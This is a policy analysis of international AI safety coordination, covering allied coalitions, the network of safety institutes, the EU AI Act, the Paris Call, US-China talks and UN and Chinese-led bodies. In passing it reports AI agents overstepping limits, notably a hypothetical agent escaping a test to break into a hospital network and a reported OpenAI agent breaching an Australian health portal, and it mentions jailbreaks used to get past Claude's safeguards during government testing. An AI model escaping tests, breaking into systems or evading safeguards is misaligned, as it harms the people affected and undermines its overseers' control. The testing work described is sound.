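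Trust matters most for test results, because a full report on whether a model can help someone make a pathogen includes the testers' questions and the model's answers, which could help an attacker. Allies that already exchange intelligence have vetted staff and secure channels for such material. In 2024 the British and American institutes together tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and later OpenAI's o1. Each institute ran its own tests and shared its findings with the other and with the developer. The American testers used publicly available jailbreaks to get past Sonnet's built-in safeguards in most cases.

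Governments were already separating trusted partners from everyone else at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) defended Britain's decision to invite China, which signed the summit's general statement on risks. But he also announced a narrower agreement, which did not include China, between companies and "like-minded governments" to test models before release.

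Setting standards among many states is slow, so Ho and colleagues suggest in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that smaller groups may have to deal with urgent risks first. These groups could consist of states with frontier developers, or of aligned states with relevant expertise. Ho and colleagues also warn that a club of aligned countries may find it harder to enlist others later. A latecomer has to accept rules that it did not help to write, and may suspect that they serve the founders. Even so, many states that are not full members of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, adopt its standards because they see them as in their own interest.

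### A partnership of the United States and its allies

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes such a coalition, with four institutions that build on one another. Each country would regulate its largest training runs. An international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would check that national rules met a common standard. A chip agreement would bar exports of the most advanced AI chips to countries without certified rules. Finally, the United States, its allies and leading companies would pool money and computing power to train frontier models.

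His proposed allies are liberal democracies, including Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the EU. He leaves China out of the joint project because frontier models matter to national security and the risk of espionage and theft is very high. For the same reason, he doubts the popular comparison with CERN, the European physics laboratory, and prefers the F-35 fighter programme as a model. Allies paid into that American-led project and received technology and the right to bid for contracts in return. He concedes that it became notorious for delays and cost overruns.

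Belfield compares the allied project with one run by private companies and one run by a single country. He ranks the allied project first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, resistance to misuse and avoiding a hostile race, second for security and last for feasibility. These are one author's judgements, and the low rank for feasibility may outweigh the rest. The United States would have to share decisions with countries whose AI companies are well behind its own.

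The main reason for the United States to accept the plan would be that it depends on the allies for advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced chips with machines from ASML in the Netherlands, and many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies. Nuclear goods under export control, by comparison, each have between six and 59 manufacturers. The allies could threaten to put these resources into a project of their own. Belfield regards that as a second-best option, partly because the threat is not very credible when the East Asian allies rely on the United States for their defence against China. The plan also assumes that progress will keep depending on huge amounts of computing power. If developers learned to train strong models with far fewer chips, the allies would have less to bargain with.

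### The network of safety institutes

The closest thing to a standing coalition today is a network of AI safety institutes that began in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. France takes part both directly and through the EU.

In December 2025, after talks in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, Britain took over as coordinator, and the new name reflected the group's changing priorities. It dropped the word "safety", although several members kept the word in the names of their own institutes.

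The American government's stated aims in the network include promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence, according to *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. A member can pursue those aims and still agree with the others on how to measure what a model can do. Agreeing on how safe a model must be before release would be harder, because such a requirement could delay American products.

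#### Three joint tests

The network's most practical work has been joint testing. In three exercises from late 2024 to mid-2025, institutes tried out shared tests on the same models and compared their methods and results.

American, British and Singaporean experts led the first joint test, on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts when it had to answer from a given text. Small differences in how the institutes set up a test affected the scores, so two governments could report different results for the same model without either making a mistake.

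Singapore led the second exercise, which tested how well safeguards work in languages other than English. The testers gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Mandarin, French, Kiswahili and Telugu. Some prompts asked for help with crimes or with breaches of privacy and intellectual property, and others were jailbreaks. Human reviewers and an AI model both graded the answers. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the AI grader's reliability also varied by language. A country that relied on English-language tests could overestimate how well a model would behave with its own citizens.

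The third exercise tested AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks. Every member except the United States took part. The testers were more interested in method than in scores. One lesson was that they had to read an agent's steps as well as its final result, because an agent may wrongly appear safe if a broken tool stopped it from committing fraud.

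#### What the members exchange

The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes eight points of agreement and five open questions that the network published in February 2026. Members agree that testers should state the purpose of an evaluation before they run it, explain their methods so that others can repeat it, estimate the uncertainty in their results and check transcripts for errors. They also want reports whose main findings a non-specialist can understand, and tests that take account of different languages and cultures. The open questions include whether every test should start from a theory of how a capability leads to harm, how to test a whole product and not just the model inside it, and what information testers should share.

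The network completed its first guidance document when it met in Seoul in July 2026, 20 months after its founding. The Frontier Model Forum took the same time to turn its mandate into a signed agreement. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance is for independent evaluators and covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and drawing out a model's full abilities. Three institutes had also written papers on the open questions. France's institute advised testers with limited resources to ask first what decision a test would inform, and to start with light tests that show whether deeper ones are worthwhile. Singapore's wrote about realistic tests of whole systems. Canada's argued for openness about aims and methods, but would withhold test data on biological, chemical or cyber threats and details of jailbreaks.

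Publicly, the members therefore exchange mostly methods, draft standards and experience. The network makes little visible use of the trust between its members, which is supposed to be the main advantage of a like-minded group. Work that requires more secrecy takes place in smaller arrangements, such as the British and American tests of Claude and o1. If the network keeps to sharing methods, it could admit many more countries at little risk.

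But new members would add few frontier developers. Of the current ten members, only the United States is home to several. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada have less capable models than the leading American developers. China, the other country with developers near the frontier, is not a member.

### Europe's rules for foreign developers

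A government with no frontier developers can still regulate those that want to sell in its market. The EU's AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based. A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. The European Commission can demand information, evaluate a model and, if the risk is serious enough, order the developer to withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

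The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they meet those duties. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to the most capable models, which the Act identifies mainly by a compute threshold. A signatory must write a framework for managing severe risks, send the Commission a report on each such model before putting it on the market, and often bring in outside evaluators. It must also report serious incidents by set deadlines, including two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's parameters.

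The leading Western developers have responded to the code in different ways. By August 2025, about two dozen companies had signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, objecting that other parts would harm innovation. Meta signed none of it, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No Chinese developer had signed by then.

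Meta's refusal did not exempt it from the Act. A company that rejects the code has to show compliance in another way and can expect more questions from the Commission. The Act covers any developer that sells in Europe, and a developer can leave only by stopping sales there. No company forum has a membership rule this strong. But the arrangement is a narrow channel for warnings, because reports go to the Commission and confidentiality rules limit what it can tell a company's rivals.

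### Pooling markets

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want other countries to use their markets in this way. Their October 2026 essay, summarized in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), addresses middle powers, countries with substantial economies but much less weight than the United States or China. LaForge and Orr name India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's member states. These countries would open their combined markets only to developers that accepted testing before release and independent audits. They would also share test facilities, fund safety institutes together and set up common incident reporting systems. LaForge and Orr hope for an agreed agenda by the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027, and expect it to encourage the United States and China to adopt stronger safeguards.

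Governments have more leverage over a developer when they set safety terms together, because much of the cost of testing a model arises only once, however many countries accept the result. Suppose a developer makes a profit of $2 billion a year in each of three countries, and meeting their safety terms would cost it $3 billion a year in total, whether one country requires them or all three do. If one country acts alone, the developer will leave, because it would lose only $2 billion in profit by doing so. If all three act together, leaving would mean giving up $6 billion in profit, so the developer complies.

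The same calculation shows the limits of this pressure. If the terms included a long delay before release anywhere in the world, the developer would lose income in every market while it waited. Complying might then cost $10 billion, and the developer would abandon all three countries. Market access is therefore a better tool for securing tests and audits than for slowing development.

Developers do sometimes withhold products from a market. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a version of Llama that could handle images as well as text, and blamed unpredictable regulation. In a pooled market, each government would also be tempted to drop its conditions and get a new model while its partners waited. LaForge and Orr point out that more than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for closer coordination and an international AI agency. That is a sign of interest, but endorsing a call is much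 easier for a government than turning away a product its own companies want.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers, many of them by video. The result was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a voluntary declaration that governments and companies both signed. The text, which the Dutch government published as the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), has three main parts:

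- **Evaluation.** The signatories will set up a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They will publish findings that are not sensitive in a standard format and create a public repository for them.
- **Responsibility.** Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will also build in ways to shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use. Governments recognise the need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.
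- **Information sharing.** The signatories commit themselves to reporting and early warning systems. Governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels for raising concerns.

The wording is looser on some of the most important points. Developers promise to support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. The signatories recognise the value of sharing timely information about serious incidents and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help, but they do not create one. The promise to shut down models cannot cover copies of open-weight models that other people hold, though the text acknowledges the danger of removing safeguards from such models.

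Governments published conflicting lists of signatories. Canada's list, as reported in Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), has six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The German news agency report *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* attributes the same six to the Élysée, the French president's office. The Dutch version adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. But Japan decided not to join because its government did not want to prejudge any particular approach, according to ASCII's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026). Leaders of all three added countries attended the meeting, so the Dutch list probably mixes participants with signatories, and the list of six is safer to use.

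Canada's list also has ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society organisations signed as well: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and representatives of the United Nations and the OECD took part, but the United States did not sign. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, notes that Google, Meta and China are also missing. The Élysée's list of participants had no official representative of the EU, whose rules already bind several signatories. The declaration remains open to new signatories.

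In practice, "like-minded" seems to mean willing to sign a particular text. Of the governments that signed the Paris Call, only Canada and France belong to the institutes' network in their own right. Finland and the Netherlands are linked to it through the EU, while Bahrain and Norway have no link. Bahrain, a monarchy, also would not meet Belfield's test of liberal democracy. The companies that signed include three of the six in the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing pilot.

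CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the declaration lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc observes that it sets no shared limits on risk. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, the law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau supports everything in the statement but predicts that it will fail unless regulators follow it up. His criticism is strongest for countries that have no law to back their commitments. In France, Finland and the Netherlands, the AI Act already imposes some of the same duties on the same developers, so the new promises matter mainly where they go beyond the Act.

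### Leverage over the United States and China

The Canadian technology publication BetaKit doubts that the Paris Call can work without the two countries that lead in AI. This is the main objection to any such coalition, and the answer differs for American and Chinese developers.

A coalition can reach American companies even if their government doesn't join. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call without their government, and most of the leading American developers signed the European code. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of European rules through global companies the Brussels effect. Whether a rule spreads this way depends on what it covers. A developer can add a filter only for European users. But a test for dangerous biological knowledge examines the model itself, and if the developer sells that model worldwide, fixing a problem the test finds benefits customers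 everywhere.

The US government can retaliate, however. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American technology companies. The EU can withstand such a threat better than Canada or Norway can alone, which is another argument for pooling markets.

Chinese developers are harder to influence. Those that earn most of their income at home lose little if a foreign market closes. Several also publish open-weight models, which people in a coalition country can download even if the developer has not met the coalition's terms. A government can stop local cloud companies from offering such a model, but it cannot easily stop private use. The coalition has more influence over the chips that future Chinese models will need, but that influence depends on American policy as well as on Taiwan and the Netherlands.

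Market pressure may also miss the most dangerous stage of development, because a company can use a powerful model internally for months before it sells anything. In a letter that Prime Minister Andy Burnham cited on 30 November 2026, the UK institute warned that AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the institute also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. A condition on sales does little about a model that its developer uses only internally. The Paris Call covers internal use, but only with a voluntary promise.

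Skilled testers can sometimes get access to such models when a regulator cannot. Burnham told the United Nations in September that Britain could act as an "honest broker", and his office said it expected "full and total visibility" of new frontier models, according to the Otago Daily Times' *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards*. Developers have reasons to cooperate, since a good outside test can find a flaw before customers or attackers do. But they can refuse access as long as it is voluntary. The European Commission has more legal power over developers, so Britain and the EU would gain from working together. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which would help governments that cannot afford their own laboratory to judge a developer's claims.

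Burnham wants the G20, a much wider group that includes both the United States and China, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain holds the presidency in 2027. According to 10 Downing Street, the compact would require human control of AI, openness about risks, checks by independent experts, and protection of the technology from people who would misuse it. The institute was due to publish proposed international standards for discussion before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. China has not been part of the network that wrote the shared testing guidance, so the negotiations could test Ho and colleagues' claim that founding a club makes it harder to bring in others later.

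## The case for including rivals, from a US-China channel to bodies open to every state

A coalition of allies leaves out China, the only country besides the United States with several developers near the frontier. Some people argue that any group whose measures slow development must include both countries, because neither will slow down while the other keeps going. Others want to include every country that AI could harm, even if it builds none. A group of two governments could satisfy the first argument, but satisfying the second would take nearly two hundred members.

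### Why neither country would slow down alone

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They believe leading companies are close to automating that research, and that AI could then advance faster than people can understand or control it. They write that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down on its own. They asked for a way to slow down if that becomes necessary, not for a pause.

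The signatories include Dario Amodei and four other co-founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta. They disagree about what should follow. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wants the companies to design the tools voluntarily before the government steps in. The statement is good evidence that many insiders see a problem, but much weaker evidence about whether Chinese developers would cooperate, since the signatories named by The Decoder all work for American-owned companies.

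Suppose American developers are six months ahead of Chinese ones, and a thorough safety test delays each new model by three months. If both countries require the test, the gap stays at six months. If only the United States requires it, the gap shrinks to three months after one model and disappears after two. If only China requires it, the gap grows to nine months after one model. Each country therefore does better in the race by skipping the test, whatever the other does, even if both would prefer that everyone tested. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to test does not solve it, because each country gains by secretly breaking its promise. Each therefore needs a way to check that the other is testing.

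This reasoning applies only to measures that slow a developer down. A developer loses almost no time by repairing a known jailbreak, so it has no reason to wait for its rivals. Even a slow test may be worth running when rivals don't run it, if it prevents an accident that would delay the developer for longer.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

The US and Chinese governments had occasionally discussed AI before 2026. Presidents Biden and Xi first put it on a summit agenda in 2023, and officials held a dialogue dedicated to AI in Geneva in May 2024 (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). In November 2024, the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

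President Trump and President Xi went further in Washington in September 2026, when they agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which match almost word for word except for the name of the technology. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term for all AI, while the Chinese State Council referred to AI in both cases. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and the State Council said "in November 2026".

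The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the American term, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), but the Chinese text does not use it. The difference may be only stylistic, but it could cause trouble if officials have to decide whether an event counts. "Superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than any person, and the agents that have broken into computer systems so far are well short of that.

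Economic officials run the talks. Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the first round in September, and their teams prepared the next one through the two countries' trade negotiations, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, which also says both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the meeting as due that month. It is unconfirmed whether the meeting took place as planned.

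Trump and Xi met on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions it covers. The presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

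#### How a warning would travel

Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into the network of a Chinese hospital. The company has to notice and tell officials in Washington. Those officials must decide whether the event is serious enough to report, then reach someone in Beijing who can warn the hospital. Beijing must also believe that the break-in was an accident and not an attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche doubts that either government currently has a way to give the other that assurance.

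Most of these steps need rules that the two governments have not published. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each country would first have to make its large AI companies report serious incidents at home. The governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably employ technical staff to run the channel. Triolo thinks an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would likely trigger a notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and says anything affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

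The Chinese side has similar questions. In *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, listed three likely topics for November after speaking to people involved in the negotiations. The first was a shared way to classify risks, so that both sides mean the same thing by a serious loss of control. The second was a set of rules for what each side must report, how soon, with what details, and what happens if it fails to. The third was a wider discussion in which China would take a full part and more countries would be heard. In mid-November, Bessent said that if one country's model was involved in a serious incident, its government should have a way to alert the other quickly. But according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), no public statement said who would staff the channel or what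 would follow an alert.

A warning channel is easier to agree on than a limit on the pace of AI development because it hardly affects the race. China gains from an early warning about an escaped American agent even if neither country slows down. But the warning also reveals that a company in the sender's country lost control, and it may show what the company's models can do. Triolo therefore expects the channel to last only if both sides protect sensitive information.

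Few observers expect the talks to lead soon to limits on development. Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the September agreements may be close to the most that current relations allow, because China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. He still thinks talking could help both governments understand the risks of advanced AI and build some confidence between them.

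### What rivals could safely work on together

If the two countries do want to go beyond warnings, they need to know which kinds of joint work are safe. Bucknall and colleagues try to answer this for research on AI safety. They ask four questions about any project with a rival:

- Could it make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways?
- Could the rival gain more from it than its partner does?
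- Could it expose other national secrets, such as weak points in a power grid?
- Could it give a hostile partner a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software?

They then apply these questions to four areas of work, and judge verification research and the writing of shared protocols to be the safest.

Verification means checking a claim about an AI system or the computers behind it, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. Learning to count computing power does little to help anyone build a better model. Rivals can also agree in advance on what an inspector may see. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Inspectors in a data centre might still learn about its hardware and security, and a partner might plant a hidden weakness in the checking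 tool and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people who find flaws. They also say that methods for verifying the use of computing power are at an early stage.

Protocols are written procedures and shared definitions, such as what counts as an AI incident, what level of risk is unacceptable, and how to protect a model's parameters from theft. They mostly record what both sides already know, so sharing them reveals little. The danger is political, because countries often use standards to help their own companies. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of Chinese actors promoting telecommunications standards that favoured them and then applying these to foreign firms in China, though they add that such misuse is the exception.

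Software and computing power for safety research are harder to share because they have so many other uses. A package that speeds up safety experiments may also speed up work on stronger models. Some tools carry little risk, including the testing software that the British institute and a Singaporean foundation have already released. Evaluations are also harder to share, because testing whether a model could attack a country's infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure, and tests for weapons knowledge can reveal other security secrets.

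This ranking reflects the opinion of 22 researchers, most of them at Western institutions, and is not a measurement. They assessed the risks of cooperation and left its benefits for later work, so a low-risk topic could still have little benefit. Verification is useful because an agreement on pace would collapse without it, but research on verification methods is much easier to accept than inspections.

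The November agenda mixes safe and risky topics. The Straits Times reports that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. If officials describe how they organise a test and decide whether a model has passed, they are writing protocols. Exchanging the questions they use to test for biological weapons falls in the area that Bucknall and colleagues consider harder. In Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposes that the talks turn next to what developers must do before they release a system, which the two governments could discuss without sharing test questions.

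### What Chinese developers have promised

Chinese companies and institutes have made public commitments that closely resemble Western ones. Zhipu, a Beijing developer, was among the 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The signatories promised to publish the levels of risk they would not accept, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels.

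Later that year, 17 Chinese firms, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed a domestic set of commitments to create safety teams, test models by simulating attacks, protect data and be more open about what their models can do. Bucknall and colleagues trace these commitments to a think tank under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, so the government has some connection to them, though they are voluntary.

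The most detailed Chinese document on severe risks is a framework published in July 2025 by researchers at the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. It sets yellow lines, which serve as early warnings, and red lines, which mark risks that developers should not accept. The laboratory tested a range of models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. It reported that none had crossed a red line but many had crossed a yellow one, most often for their ability to persuade people. The models are now old, so the method is more useful than the results.

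These documents suggest that American and Chinese experts could understand each other, since they worry about many of the same dangers and use similar thresholds. Researchers from the two countries also write more AI papers together than those from any other pair of countries, and since 2017 China has been the Americans' most frequent foreign partner on AI safety. The documents cannot show whether a Chinese company would delay a profitable model, and most Western commitments leave the same doubt about Western companies. That doubt is one reason to involve governments that can order a delay.

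### The military objection

Many American officials object that helping China with AI safety could help its armed forces. Some safety methods, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, make the model both less harmful and more useful. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent argues that American companies must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks.

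The best reply is a Cold War example from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. Preventing Soviet weapons from going off by mistake made Americans safer too, and the devices were simple enough to explain without giving away secrets about the weapons. Warnings about escaped AI agents and a shared definition of an incident are similar. But a method that keeps an AI agent under control might also make a military more willing to rely on the agent, whereas a lock does not improve a missile. Governments therefore have to judge each measure separately, and formal models of sharing between rivals can help them.

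The United States can also cooperate with China while competing with it. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips. On 20 November, Bessent defended both the limits and cooperation with China. He said that requiring a human in major military operations had nothing to do with competition.

His point about cyberattacks can also support including China. If attackers choose the models with the weakest safeguards, better safeguards on Chinese models would protect Americans too. The amount of protection depends on how far Chinese open-weight models lag behind the leading American ones, and on whether attackers can remove the safeguards.

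### Why every exposed country might claim a place

An agreement between Washington and Beijing would leave out most of the people an AI accident could hurt. In 2026, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal. Australia did not build the agent and had no control over how OpenAI used it. If people affected by a decision should have a say in it, Australians have a claim to some say in how companies run such systems.

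United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres argued in Shanghai in July 2026 that every nation needs a seat at the table. AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", he said, as KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports. This is an argument from consent, because few people outside the United States and China have had any chance to accept or refuse the risks that developers there are taking. Giving their governments a seat only partly solves this, particularly where the government is not accountable to them either.

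A more practical argument for broad membership is that it may improve compliance. The American chip rules of 16 November also cover overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. A country that hosts such centres can help developers get around a limit on training even if it has no AI companies of its own, but it may enforce the limit more willingly if it helped write it. Ho and colleagues raised the same problem about latecomers to a club.

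Not all of these arguments support full membership. A country exposed to accidents needs prompt warnings and someone to call, but not details of jailbreaks that still work. Consent requires a vote or some other real influence over the rules. The argument from compliance applies only to countries that can undermine a rule, such as those with large data centres, and it gives them a reason to join before the rule is final.

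### The United Nations panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and write an annual summary of the evidence, without telling governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting for governments, companies, researchers and others. The Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

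In February 2026, the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. A universal body can therefore start work without the approval of the country with the most frontier developers. But the panel cannot make those developers hand over test results, so it will depend on published research and what companies choose to share.

A scientific panel is probably the best use of universal membership. Each country's evidence adds to the rest, so a missing contributor does less damage than it would to an agreement on the pace of AI development. The interim international scientific report on AI safety of May 2024 is a precedent, as it drew on 30 countries, including the United States and China. Bucknall and colleagues see it as proof that very different states can agree on the science, although they warn that political pressure could distort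 such work.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has set up a separate body that any state can join. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. WAICO aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) reports that the founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, as well as ten African and twelve Asian countries.

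By November, 38 countries had signed. China was the first to ratify, as Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported on 9 November. The next day, EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) described the organisation as still preparing to become fully operational. Russia accepted the agreement through a government decree that took effect on 26 November. The Russian business site Klerk.ru, in *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), gives the same date for the agreement itself, but it may have confused the agreement with the decree. At the start of December 2026, WAICO had a signed agreement, a host city and formal acceptance from at least two countries, but no public record of work on safety.

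Its plans mainly aim to spread AI. Klerk.ru lists exchanges of experience and technology, help with national strategies, joint research and education, and the use of AI in industry and medicine. These could help safety indirectly, because a country with trained specialists can better handle an incident. Nothing on the list would require a developer to report a dangerous flaw or delay a model.

### A comparison of fifteen AI bodies and agreements

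*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, June 2026) tries to show how WAICO differs from existing institutions. It uses public documents to give 15 international bodies and agreements several scores each. It also records each one's entry test, such as shared values or location in a region, and rates how broad its membership is, from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a body open to all.

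To measure aims, they scored how much each document stresses certain principles, with 0 for no emphasis, 0.5 for some and 1 for a lot. They then combined five of these scores:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A negative result means that the document leans towards rights and safety, and a positive one that it leans towards sovereignty and development. Eight of the fifteen are enough to show the pattern:

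| Body or agreement | Entry test | Breadth | Orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Open to every state | 1.00 | +2.0 |
| BRICS statement on AI | Club | 0.40 | +2.0 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | Open to every state | 1.00 | +1.0 |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Open to every state | 1.00 | 0.0 |
| Bletchley summit | Club | 0.60 | −1.0 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Shared values | 0.25 | −1.0 |
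| Council of Europe AI convention | Shared values | 0.40 | −1.5 |
| EU AI Act | Region | 0.33 | −2.0 |

Only WAICO and the Chinese government's 2023 declaration on AI combined universal membership with a strong emphasis on sovereignty and development. None of the eight Western-led bodies made development a central aim, while six of the other seven did. Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO fills a gap, and think it will most likely become a place where developing countries work out common positions to take elsewhere.

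No body open to every state had a negative score, while every body that required shared values did, and this result may matter more for sharing safety measures. So joining an open body gives a country a place in the discussion, but usually not in a group focused mainly on safety.

However, the formula is flawed because it adds three principles and subtracts only two. A document that fully supported all five would score +1 and appear to lean towards development, while one that mentioned none would score 0. The formula also counts safety against development, so no body can score well on both, although many governments want both. The scores therefore only roughly summarise emphasis, and they do not measure how much useful safety work a body does.

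There are other reasons for caution. Guey and colleagues chose 15 cases out of more than a hundred and scored them themselves, without formally testing whether other readers would give the same scores. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The study also compares a proposal with bodies that already operate, and founding statements tend to be broader and more hopeful than negotiated laws. In June, WAICO scored only 1 out of 5 for organisation (a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership). It would score higher now that it has a founding agreement and a list of signatories.

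The paper predicted that WAICO would attract mostly developing countries, set no political test for entry, and share few members with the Global Partnership on AI, a group that advanced democracies founded in 2020. The list of founders supports the first prediction. Xinhua's account of the agreement mentions only one political condition, support for the purposes of the UN Charter, which every UN member has already accepted. Brazil and Serbia belong to both WAICO and the Global Partnership, but the overlap appears small.

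### Whether so many countries can agree

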